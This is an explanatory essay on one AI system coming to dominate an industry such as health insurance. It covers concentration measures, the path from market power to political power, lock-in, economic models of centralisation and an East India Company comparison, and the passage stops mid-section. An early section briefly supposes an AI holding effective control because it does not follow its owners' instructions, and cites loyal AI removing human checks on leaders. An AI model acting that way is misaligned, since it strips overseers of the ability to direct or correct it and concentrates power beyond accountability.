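# When one AI system controls a large share of an industry: economic power, political power and reversibility

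## What it means for one AI system to control an industry

An AI system is a model together with the software, data and permissions through which it makes or shapes decisions. One such system could come to make most of the important decisions in an industry, even if the industry still contained many companies. This would be a variant of monopoly, the supply of a whole market by one company, which economists and courts have studied for well over a century. Whoever directed the system would have a great deal of economic power, which they might turn into political power. The country might then find the system very hard to remove.

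Suppose one AI system sets the premium on four out of five health policies sold in a country. The system also decides whether insurers pay for those policyholders' operations, and it runs the schedules of most hospitals, so it picks the surgeon and the date. Staff are formally allowed to overrule it, but they review only a small fraction of cases. A family that dislikes its insurer can switch, but the new insurer will probably use the same system.

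No AI system controls an industry today, and no US health insurer does either, at least nationally. *AMA* (2025), a Becker's news summary of the American Medical Association's yearly study of insurers, reports that UnitedHealth Group, the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, had 16% of the national market in 2024. But in 47% of metropolitan areas, a single insurer had at least half the market.

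One AI system could come to control an industry in three ways. The most familiar is that a company uses its own system to win most of the market, because it prices risk better or handles claims more cheaply than its rivals. This is an ordinary monopoly, except that AI caused it. A competition authority can see it in sales figures and knows whom to sue, since the system's owner (the company or people who control it) is also the seller.

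An insurance market can also have a dozen insurers, each with its own brand and sales force, while most of them rent the same AI system from one supplier, which may sell no insurance itself. The supplier's control depends on what the insurers delegate. An insurer that uses the system only to draft letters gives up very little. But insurers compete mainly on price, so an insurer whose staff accept the system's premiums without checking them has given up its main competitive decision.

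The remaining possibility is that the AI holds effective control. It still has a legal owner, but no human directs what it does, perhaps because nobody understands the operation well enough to give useful instructions, or because the system does not follow instructions. Accounts of how owners might lose this much control are hypothetical. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes a step in that direction. Heads of companies have always needed boards and senior executives, who can object or rebel, and loyal AI systems could make those people unnecessary. Stead and Hobbs have in mind a human leader who benefits from this change, but it would also remove most of the people who would notice if the leader were no longer in charge.

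### Counting companies and counting decision-makers

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most customers. In health insurance, worse terms might mean more refused claims or a longer wait for an answer. Some markets are natural monopolies, which one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water pipes are the usual example, and people disagree about whether AI-run insurance would be another.

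Power can also come from controlling successive stages of an industry. Economists call this vertical integration when one company owns the stages, as when an insurer owns clinics. The system in the opening example works across insurance and hospitals, although no one owns both. The danger is similar, because if the system schedules everyone's operations, it could give later dates to a rival insurer's patients.

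The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all the companies in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small companies scores close to zero. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

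If five insurers each have 20% of the market, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Suppose four of them hand their pricing and claims decisions to one AI system, while the fifth keeps its own staff. The index is still 2,000 when counted by company, but when counted by decision-maker, the AI system has 80% of the market and the fifth insurer has 20%, so the index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. Without any merger, the market has become as concentrated as one with about one and a half equal competitors.

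That last point matters because the main American screen for concentration applies to mergers. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classifies a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a company with over 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption. These thresholds survived the change of administration. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a legal guide updated in July 2026, describes them as still shaping merger review.

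If two of the five insurers merged, the index would rise by 800 points to 2,800 and the new company would have 40% of the market, so both tests would flag the merger. If four insurers adopted the same system, the index would rise by 4,800 points when shares are counted by decision-maker, six times as much, but probably nobody would have to tell the government. According to Chambers, the duty to notify applies when a transaction transfers voting securities, assets or similar interests, and an ordinary software subscription transfers none of these.

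The Sherman Act still applies. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a court could ask whether four contracts with one supplier amount to an agreement among the four customers. There is little official guidance on this question. The antitrust agencies withdrew their long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible replacements, and it covers algorithmic pricing and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

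The figure of 6,800 is an upper bound because it treats the four insurers as a single decision-maker. If the supplier runs a separate copy for each insurer, feeds it only that insurer's data and sets it to win customers from the other three, the insurers may keep undercutting one another. The index would then greatly overstate the loss of competition. Even the ordinary index, counted by company, is a rough guide to market power. Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise simply because efficient companies win customers.

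The answer also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu calculates a concentration score of only about 1,150 for usage of the leading AI models, equivalent to nearly nine equal providers, but 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips. The low score for models is some reassurance against a single supplier of AI in general. But one supplier could still dominate a specialised product such as claims software, even if the model underneath had eight substitutes.

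### From market power to political power

A small company in a crowded market has little reason to lobby, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Competition also leaves it no spare profit to spend on lobbying. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that market power gives a company both a stronger reason to lobby and more money to do it.

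Market power gives a company the means to influence politics, most obviously through higher profits. It also makes the company's promises believable. Outright bribes are illegal and fairly rare, so a common inducement is the unspoken prospect of a good job after public office, which is worth something only if the company is still around. Zingales notes that at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was worth less than one from JPMorgan Chase because people doubted that Citigroup would survive.

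Market power also gives a company a reason to seek political influence. A company with large profits has more to fear from politicians who might tax, regulate or seize them, especially if it owes its position to arriving first rather than to any special skill. It uses its influence to block competitors or soften regulation, which protects its market power and the profits that pay for more influence. Zingales calls this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

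The evidence that lobbying buys influence is mostly suggestive. Zingales cites a finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied, but those banks may differ from the rest in other ways. The sums are also surprisingly small. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its $80 billion in revenue. Zingales takes this as a sign that large companies rarely need to pay to get their way, but it could equally mean that little influence is for sale.

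Zingales therefore prefers to look at results. One of his cases is the 1998 merger of Citicorp with the insurer Travelers to form Citigroup, at a time when banks could not legally merge with insurers. Congress changed the law the following year. Robert Rubin, who as Treasury secretary had worked to persuade fellow Democrats to support the change, joined Citigroup that October at $15 million a year. The sequence fits the theory well, but it is a single case that Zingales selected.

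The loop can also break. Zingales lists conditions that weaken it, including independent courts and prosecutors, a press that companies do not control, and limits on campaign money. The United States brought its industrial monopolies under control in this way over about four decades of reform, starting in 1907. New technology can also break the loop. Blockbuster's network of video shops kept competitors out until people could rent films over the internet.

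A reply from the American Institute for Economic Research objects that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, a government that takes de facto control of companies. Zingales does discuss states that are too strong, and wants a balance between state and corporate power. But the objection still matters for an AI system that decides most medical claims, because a government that took control of the system's owner would also control those decisions.

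The owner of such a system could gain political influence through lobbying and campaign money. A sole supplier has an advantage here beyond its budget, because it faces no opposition from within its industry, whereas rival insurers, for example, often want opposite things from a law and partly cancel each other out. The owner could also gain influence from the state's own dependence on the service. If public hospitals run on the system, a minister who suspends it has to accept cancelled operations. Stead and Hobbs expect that whoever controls indispensable AI services could "dictate terms, resist governance".

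Control of information is a third channel. A regulator who suspects that the system refuses valid claims needs claims data that the owner holds. In an older case, according to Zingales, the chemical company DuPont contaminated water in West Virginia and delayed liability for more than 30 years by hiding information and invoking trade secrecy.

The last channel is the threat to withdraw the service or stop maintaining it. Zingales compares corporate threats to those of a successful Mafia boss, who seldom has to carry one out. The comparison is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a threat that works leaves almost no evidence.

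### Whether control can be undone

A monopoly that customers or courts can end within a year or two is a much smaller problem than one they cannot end at all. Which kind a monopoly is depends mostly on whether customers can leave, rivals can enter, authorities can compel a change, and the service can run without the AI system.

For customers, the main obstacle is the switching cost, which is whatever they must spend or lose to change supplier. A customer who gains *g* a year by moving, and who discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, values that gain at *g/r* if it lasts indefinitely. With a switching cost of *S*, the customer moves only if

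*g/r* > *S*

Suppose an insurer would save $10 million a year by switching to a rival system, and discounts at 10%. If the saving is permanent, it is worth $100 million today. Moving the records, retraining staff and running both systems side by side would cost $120 million, so the insurer stays. By the same rule, the owner of the current system can charge up to $12 million a year (*r* × *S*) more than an equally good rival before this customer leaves. If the insurer expects the saving to last only five years, it is worth about $38 million, and the owner can charge even more.

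Households seem to switch even less than the rule implies. LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) reports Ben Handel's estimate that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not changing health plans. If the gain from switching were lasting, then at a 10% discount rate staying put would make sense only if switching cost more than $20,000, which is more than the paperwork could cost. *When Less is More* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2022) found a smaller loss among Oregon school district employees, who could have saved $600 on average with a cheaper plan. On California's insurance exchange, where four companies dominate, *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) put the cost of inertia at 44% of the average premium. But it also found that removing inertia would worsen adverse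 selection, in which people who expect high medical bills gather in the most generous plans and drive up those plans' premiums.

High switching costs keep rivals out too, because they make customers reluctant to move. Rivals also need data to learn from and a way to connect to the hospitals, so they depend heavily on interoperability, the ability of competing systems to exchange data and work together. Without it, a company with a better claims system may find no buyers.

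Authorities can order a structural remedy, which splits a company or makes it sell a part, or a conduct remedy, which leaves the company whole but restricts or requires some behaviour, such as sharing data with rivals. Either can take many years to obtain. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. The case reached trial only in April 2025, and the FTC lost that November and appealed in January 2026. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. An owner with enough influence over the White House could now hope to stop both federal agencies.

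Even a court order is of limited use if the service cannot run without the system. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among the ways power becomes entrenched, and note that it can arise simply because the alternatives disappear. In the health care example, the alternatives are mostly people: underwriters who can price a policy, claims staff who know the rules, and hospital schedulers. If insurers and hospitals stopped employing them ten years ago, patients would suffer much of the harm from switching the system off. This is lock-in, in which customers or authorities want a change but find it too costly or slow to make. A regulator can check for lock-in in advance by asking each hospital how many days it could schedule operations by hand and who would do it.

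## Why one AI system might come to run an industry, and why it might not

Economists have an old reason for doubting that one decision-maker could run a whole industry. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for an economy. Friedrich Hayek answered in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no board could ever have that information. Only people on the spot know which truck is about to travel half empty or which merchant has spare stock. They often cannot put this knowledge into words, and it goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that those people should make the decisions.

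The argument applies to large companies too. A hospital director may know which surgeon runs late and which local doctors send their patients elsewhere, but head office usually does not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect control to move towards the centre if AI can collect this kind of knowledge and use it centrally. They use a small mathematical model to work out when this would happen.

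### How ownership changes the incentive to invest

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers. Their example is a café franchise, but the model also fits two hospitals, each with its own director. Either headquarters owns both hospitals or each director owns one. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as the months a director spends winning over local doctors, and afterwards they divide the proceeds. People who expect others to take most of the gain from their effort put in less, so the choice of owner affects how much the hospitals produce.

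The three parties split the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over all six orders in which the three could arrive. The directors cannot do business with each other without headquarters, so in the three orders where a director arrives before headquarters, that director adds only what one person can produce alone. In one order the director arrives second, just after headquarters, and in the other two the director arrives last.

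Suppose one more unit of a director's effort is worth *v* when that director works with headquarters and they have only the director's own hospital. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add two parameters:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1. If headquarters controls both hospitals, the same effort is worth λ*v*. Shorter operations, for instance, are worth more if headquarters can fill the free slots with patients from the other hospital.
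- The local autonomy parameter, α, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of *v* that the director could still produce with the hospital but without headquarters.

Write *G* for the value of the effort when all three work together, which does not depend on who owns what. The director's reward for the extra unit is then

Central ownership: *G*/3 + λ*v*/6

Local ownership: *G*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2

The term α*v*/2 is the director's fallback if talks with headquarters fail. Under central ownership the director has no hospital and therefore no fallback. Central ownership still gives the director the stronger incentive if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, and multiplying by six gives

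λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both hospitals, so central ownership produces more in total whenever the inequality holds. It could also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' work matters much more than the directors' work.

For a hospital chain with α = 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6. If *v* is $60,000, a director who owns the hospital gets $10,000 + $6,000 = $16,000 for the extra effort, on top of *G*/3. Under central ownership, the director gets the same $16,000 for it when λ is 1.6, and $20,000 when λ is 2. If the hospitals could do nearly as well alone, with α at 0.8, λ would have to exceed 3.4, so coordination would have to more than triple the value of a director's effort.

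### How AI removes Hayek's obstacle

The model captures Hayek's objection by adding another asset, each director's knowledge. Nobody else can own it, and the director's hospital produces nothing without it. Headquarters can buy both buildings, but when it works with only one director, the other hospital is useless. As a result, λ drops out of the director's reward, while the director still loses the fallback. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination might have been.

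AI turns the knowledge into something headquarters can own. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, it makes old records usable, learns experts' habits from transcripts and sensor data, and finds patterns that no person could have listed, for example in fraud. Walmart can now learn from its till data what Hayek's shopkeeper knew about who was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it together with the hospital, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

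Headquarters also has limited attention. Even with all the information, a few executives could not think through fifty hospitals at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore let headquarters coordinate only *K* of *N* identical sites, and the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

When *N* = *K* = 2, this reduces to the earlier formula. For a chain of 50 hospitals with α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can coordinate only ten of them, 2.4 if it can coordinate 25, and 1.2 if it can coordinate all 50. A chain with a λ of 2 would pass the threshold once headquarters could coordinate 31 hospitals. AI raises *K* because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest as needed.

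The extended version assumes that the multiplier is the same whichever sites headquarters combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption. It is especially strong for hospitals, because two in the same city can share patients and surgeons, while one in Ohio and one in Arizona can share little beyond purchasing and software. The surplus in the model also includes only gains to headquarters and the managers, not to patients, so an efficient arrangement by this measure could still leave patients paying more.

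### Evidence and objections

Most of the evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to choose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the private sector, companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, more in sales than in headcount.

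All this is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. The technology was much weaker than the AI Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have in mind, and companies may buy more software because they are growing. The two also cite a finding that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. When a chain opens in a town that had one shop, national concentration goes up, but the town's shoppers may have more choice. The closest thing to a direct test was Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, in which a language model ran a small shop and failed to make a profit, though newer models have long since overtaken that one.

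Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. Some knowledge is hard to codify, and systems that learn from past data do worst on rare cases, which in medicine are often the dangerous ones. Some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back. Laws may require a licensed doctor to decide, and patients may want one even without such a law. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect less and less of the economy as AI improves.

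The legal exceptions may be weaker than they look. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) mentions American hospitals where nurses can disregard an algorithm's assessment with a doctor's approval, but are penalized if the algorithm turns out to be right. A nurse will probably follow the algorithm under those rules. Legally, the decision would still be a human's, but in practice it would have moved to whoever runs the algorithm.

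In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb makes the more basic objection that knowledge can also move outwards. In a franchise, the valuable know-how is often in marketing and supply chains at headquarters, while the manual already covers the local work. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a franchisor. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it on an innovation task.

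Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but argue that central control still works better where coordination matters a lot. So the disagreement is largely about the size of λ, which nobody seems to have measured for hospitals or insurers. Goldfarb's account looks more plausible for an independent clinic that mostly needs billing and marketing. Hospitals that share operating theatres and specialists are closer to the case Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe.

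Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cautiously conclude that the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether someone can hold those at the centre to account. Much like Zingales, they argue that companies in concentrated industries can lobby more effectively. They also argue that companies whose AI systems select and summarise the news gain influence over public debate. They add that, over time, if AI reduces the reward for education, people may invest less in it, which could weaken civic participation.

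The model is about who holds decision rights, and it does not show that one AI supplier would dominate the market. It contains a single headquarters, with no rival chain and no company selling AI. Five hospital chains could each centralise completely and use five different systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do predict more concentrated industries, and by their logic two chains would have reason to merge if coordination between them were valuable enough. But concluding that one AI system would run most of an industry requires a separate argument about the companies that supply the AI.

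### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The usual argument starts from costs. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, a market is a natural monopoly when

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

for any way of splitting the output between two companies. A large fixed cost pushes a market in this direction, because a second company has to pay it again. Training a leading AI model is expensive, and answering one more question with it is cheap. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several layers of the AI supply chain are already highly concentrated and that this follows partly from the technology.

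Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year. One model can serve many industries, so a supplier can spread the cost across customers as different as insurers and hospitals. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer suppliers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than the cost of training.

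Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that after years of fierce competition most customers end up with one supplier. Many digital platforms went through such a period, with heavy losses, before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. AI lacks the strong network effects of social media, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. But use generates data that can improve the model, and customers are slow to switch. Korinek and Vipra also describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which the laboratory with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster and might eventually leave everyone else behind.

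Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute most of this. They argue that the size of fixed costs relative to demand matters more than the absolute sum. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and over $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one supplier could serve the market for $6 billion, and a second training run would raise the total to $7 billion. If the second company adds nothing new, the market is still a natural monopoly by the textbook definition, because one supplier can serve it for less than two. But Goldstein and Salib do show that a rival could bear the duplicated cost and survive, which is the more useful point for anyone worried about monopoly.

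Training a model also gets cheaper with time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on a better model in late 2024. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's does too.

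Followers also benefit because performance rises slowly with computing power, roughly as a power law with a small exponent. If performance grew with the tenth root of computing power, for example, doubling it would take about a thousand times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79% of its performance. Whether 79% is good enough depends on the job. A hospital could probably schedule its operations with a slightly worse system. But if an insurer prices risk slightly less accurately than its rival, the rival will undercut it on healthy customers and leave it with the ones it charges too little.

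Goldstein and Salib call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant" because laboratories have changed how they improve their models. Much of the progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Good problems matter more for this than a large number of users. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, also doubts that data will protect the leaders, and argues that an advantage matters for antitrust only if it durably keeps rivals out.

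Goldstein and Salib may have gone too far here. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed laboratories could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. Goldstein and Salib also allow that user data could matter again for work that a virtual environment cannot reproduce, such as an electrician's. Insurance and medicine involve a lot of such work. A company can learn whether a claim was fraudulent or a patient recovered only by following real cases, and a company that handles more cases will see more outcomes.

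Another argument against one system running an industry is that AI products differ in ways customers care about. Some people prefer Claude's personality and others find ChatGPT better at mathematics, so many may pay for both. This is convincing for office workers, but less so for a hospital, which cannot easily run one operating theatre on schedules from two AI systems.

Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power in AI may be good. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics and studied how the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation. Companies innovate less if competition is too strong for them to expect those profits, or too weak to put pressure on them. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to the best level of competition, with about four leading companies earning extra profits for a few months until followers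 catch up. They would therefore do nothing about a natural monopoly in AI for now, and they particularly oppose regulating it like a utility. If the intelligence feedback loop stopped followers from catching up, the temporary profits would become permanent and this argument would fail.

### Prices, followers and suppliers in 2026

So far the figures mostly support Goldstein and Salib. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models had fallen by nearly 80% since January 2024, roughly halving every year. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. Eight of them now offer the best performance at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and they rarely stay in that position for more than a few months. The OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets*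 (2025) found that about 30% of the models in this leading group were replaced each month.

A lower price per token, the unit of text that suppliers charge for, does not guarantee a lower bill. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80% but a task needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The OECD brief warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising for this reason, especially for companies that use it heavily.

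Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, are the main check on the leading suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three months. A discussion of *How far behind are open models* matches DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, with closed models released five to nine months earlier. The lag could be longer for an insurer than on public tests, because developers can tune a model to those tests but not to the insurer's own claims.

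A lag of under a year makes it unlikely that the market has already tipped. It also gives little evidence of the intelligence feedback loop, although these comparisons leave out models that laboratories keep for their own use. Buyers have fewer choices among the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib count three or four companies at this level, and the OECD brief notes that Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected companies, for security reasons. An insurer with access to such a model could gain an advantage over one without it, even if both could choose among dozens of older models.

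Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that lasting market power and demonstrable harm have not appeared several years into the AI boom. That is a fair description of the market for models but a weaker forecast, because the digital platforms in Korinek and Vipra's account also competed fiercely for years before their markets tipped toward dominant firms.

### Does competition among model makers protect the industries that use them?

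If eight suppliers sell good models, none of them can easily raise its price or threaten to cut off an insurer or hospital. But competition among model makers does much less to stop one company from dominating insurance or hospital care, and it may even help that company.

For example, in the hospital chain with 50 sites and a λ of 2, headquarters must be able to coordinate 31 hospitals before central ownership is sure to win. Fierce competition among AI suppliers makes that capacity cheap, so the chain reaches the threshold sooner. Independent hospitals can buy the same models, as Goldfarb would point out, and some will use them to stay independent. But where the gains come mainly from moving patients and staff between sites, an independent hospital would miss most of them because it has no other sites.

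Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models and leave out vertical integration. They accept that existing monopolies in other markets might collect much of the profit from automation. They sketch a future in which four AI companies automate about 6% of the world economy by 2045. Each has $10 trillion in yearly revenue, but strong competition keeps its profit margin at only 1%. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as immensely powerful. A company that makes a large share of an industry's decisions could have a lot of political influence without earning monopoly profits.

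Markets for products built on the models may also concentrate, for separate reasons. The OECD brief lists network effects, switching costs and exclusive deals among them, and warns that the markets for particular uses of AI could tip toward a dominant supplier. Claims software is a plausible candidate, since an insurer that changed supplier would have to connect the new software to thousands of hospitals and clinics.

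Companies that already dominate a neighbouring market could also use that position to win the new one. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, examines how owners of chips, cloud services and operating systems might do this, for example by refusing to supply a rival or by making customers take two products together. Similarly, the owner of a hospital records system could bundle its own scheduling AI with that system, or make it difficult for a competing product to read the records.

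A new insurer can rent the same model as the market leader on its first day, but it would still lack the leader's ten years of claims data, its contracts with most of the country's hospitals, and its customers who have not bothered to switch.

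## The East India Company, a trading firm that became a government

The East India Company, an English trading firm founded in 1600, turned a commercial privilege into political rule. By the 1850s it governed most of the Indian subcontinent, directly or through dependent princes. It went much further than Citigroup or Google in Zingales's loop from market power to political power. Parliament began supervising the company in 1773 but did not remove it from government until 1858, 85 years later.

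### From charter to conquest

The company owed its monopoly to a royal charter, not to beating competitors. Elizabeth I's charter barred other English merchants from trading anywhere between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) argues that monarchs favoured such monopolies mainly because they could tax them and borrow from them. The charter gave the company little security. The monarch could cancel it at two years' notice, and James I and Charles I licensed competitors despite it. In 1641 Charles took the company's stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the company got back only about half.

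Bribery did not make the monopoly safe either. In 1695 the House of Commons investigated allegations that the company had spent over £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament. Soon afterwards William III needed money for a war with France. The company offered to lend £500,000, but a rival syndicate offered £2 million, and Parliament gave it the trade. The two companies merged in 1709. According to Bogart, it was only after 1744 that governments reliably waited for a charter to expire before renegotiating it.

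Meanwhile the company had acquired many of the powers of a state. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a study of the records of 16,740 company meetings, traces these powers through successive charters. The company could raise its own forces from 1661, received control of Bombay in 1669 and could mint money from 1677. In India it still depended on the permission of the Mughal emperors, who defeated it when it went to war with them in 1686. But their empire began to break up after 1707, and provincial rulers became largely independent.

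One of these rulers, the nawab of Bengal, captured the company's base at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, who commanded the company's troops, retook the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757, with about 3,100 men against roughly 50,000. Clive had made a deal beforehand with the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, whom the company then installed as the new nawab. The historian K.M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". This conspiracy probably mattered more than the weather, though UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes the victory mainly to a rainstorm in which only the company's soldiers kept their gunpowder dry. In 1765, after another victory, the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

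Historians disagree about whether the company intended to conquer Bengal. Parker (1977) says the directors resisted acquiring territory for a century and a half, until French competition and the Mughal collapse forced them to fight. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, argues that the conquest was deliberate even without a master plan, because Clive exploited every opening and the directors in London had long told officials to secure the company's possessions. The directors' letters support both accounts. In 1689 the directors wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India", but after Plassey they complained that Clive had forgotten his employers were merchants.

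Although the directors and shareholders legally controlled the company, they had little means of stopping him or controlling what it did in Bengal, since a letter took about five months to reach India. In 1764 the shareholders banned officials from accepting presents, but the following year the council in Calcutta took £114,000 in gifts from a new nawab.

### Taxes, soldiers and credit

Before it collected Bengal's taxes, the company shipped silver there to pay for cloth and other goods. Afterwards it could buy them with the tax money, and its silver shipments fell from £345,000 in 1764 to nothing in 1766. The taxes also paid for soldiers, who conquered more land for the company to tax.

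Robins reports that the revenue the company collected rose from £606,000 in the year before the *diwani* to £2.5 million two years after it. However, Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, puts the revenue of the three provinces at £2.6 million in 1764 and finds no dramatic rise immediately after the takeover. Robins's lower figure probably covers only the districts that the company already taxed. If so, the company at first grew rich mainly by taking over an existing tax system.

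The company spent 81% of its Indian revenue on its military in 1796–97, but its rivals spent similar shares. Roy traces the company's advantage to how it raised the money. Indian rulers often paid their commanders by giving them rights over taxes, so each war left the ruler with less money for the next one. The company kept tax collection under central control and, in return for landlords' cooperation, gave them property rights they could sell. It also held richer land. Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile, compared with £33 in the territory of the Peshwa, the leading Maratha ruler, and £14 in Mysore after the company and its allies had broken it up.

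Loans allowed the company to fight wars before it had collected the taxes to pay for them. Its debt rose from 120% of yearly revenue in 1793 to over 300% in 1809. It raised 90% of its war finance in India, at about twice the English interest rate. It could carry this debt because its revenue kept growing, from £8 million in 1800 to £13 million in 1818. Over the 1810s, debt payments fell from nearly 20% of revenue to 12%. By comparison, the Peshwa had spent about a third of his net income on debt in the 1760s.

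Some of the lenders and merchants who supported the company were Indian. A book review in Open quotes Roy's view that many Indians distrusted one another's rulers and wanted the British to take power. His view fits the merchants who moved to the company's ports for safety, but it is weaker evidence about the peasants, who paid most of the taxes and could not easily leave.

The company's army grew with its revenue. Clive told Parliament in 1769, in a speech quoted by ProMarket, that the company had 50,000 men. He may have been exaggerating, because he also claimed an income of five to six million pounds a year, more than twice Robins's peak figure for Bengal. Estimates of the army's size in 1803 vary, even between two articles by the historian William Dalrymple. *The First Predator*, in Open, gives 260,000 men, while *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, in DT Next, gives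 about 200,000, roughly twice the size of the British Army.

In 1769 the rains failed in Bengal, and famine followed. The company kept collecting taxes and raised the rate, while some of its officials bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. Robins puts its relief spending at 90,000 rupees, about half of one percent of its yearly revenue there. Warren Hastings, later the company's governor-general, estimated that 10 million people died. The historian Rajat Datta puts the number at 1.2 million.

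### Seats in Parliament

Company officials also made private fortunes in Bengal. Clive went home with about £400,000. The British called these men nabobs, a version of "nawab". UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes a widespread fear that they would corrupt Parliament by forming an unbeatable bloc. According to Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, they bought seats and MPs, and Parliament in turn supplied the company with ships and soldiers.

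Some of them first used their money to fight for control of the company. In 1763 Clive was in dispute with the company's chairman, Laurence Sulivan, over a yearly income of about £30,000 from land in Bengal. Each shareholder had one vote, however large the holding, so Clive divided his shares among more than 220 nominal owners, and Sulivan created another 160. Sulivan narrowly won, with help from government ministers, but Clive's side took control the following year.

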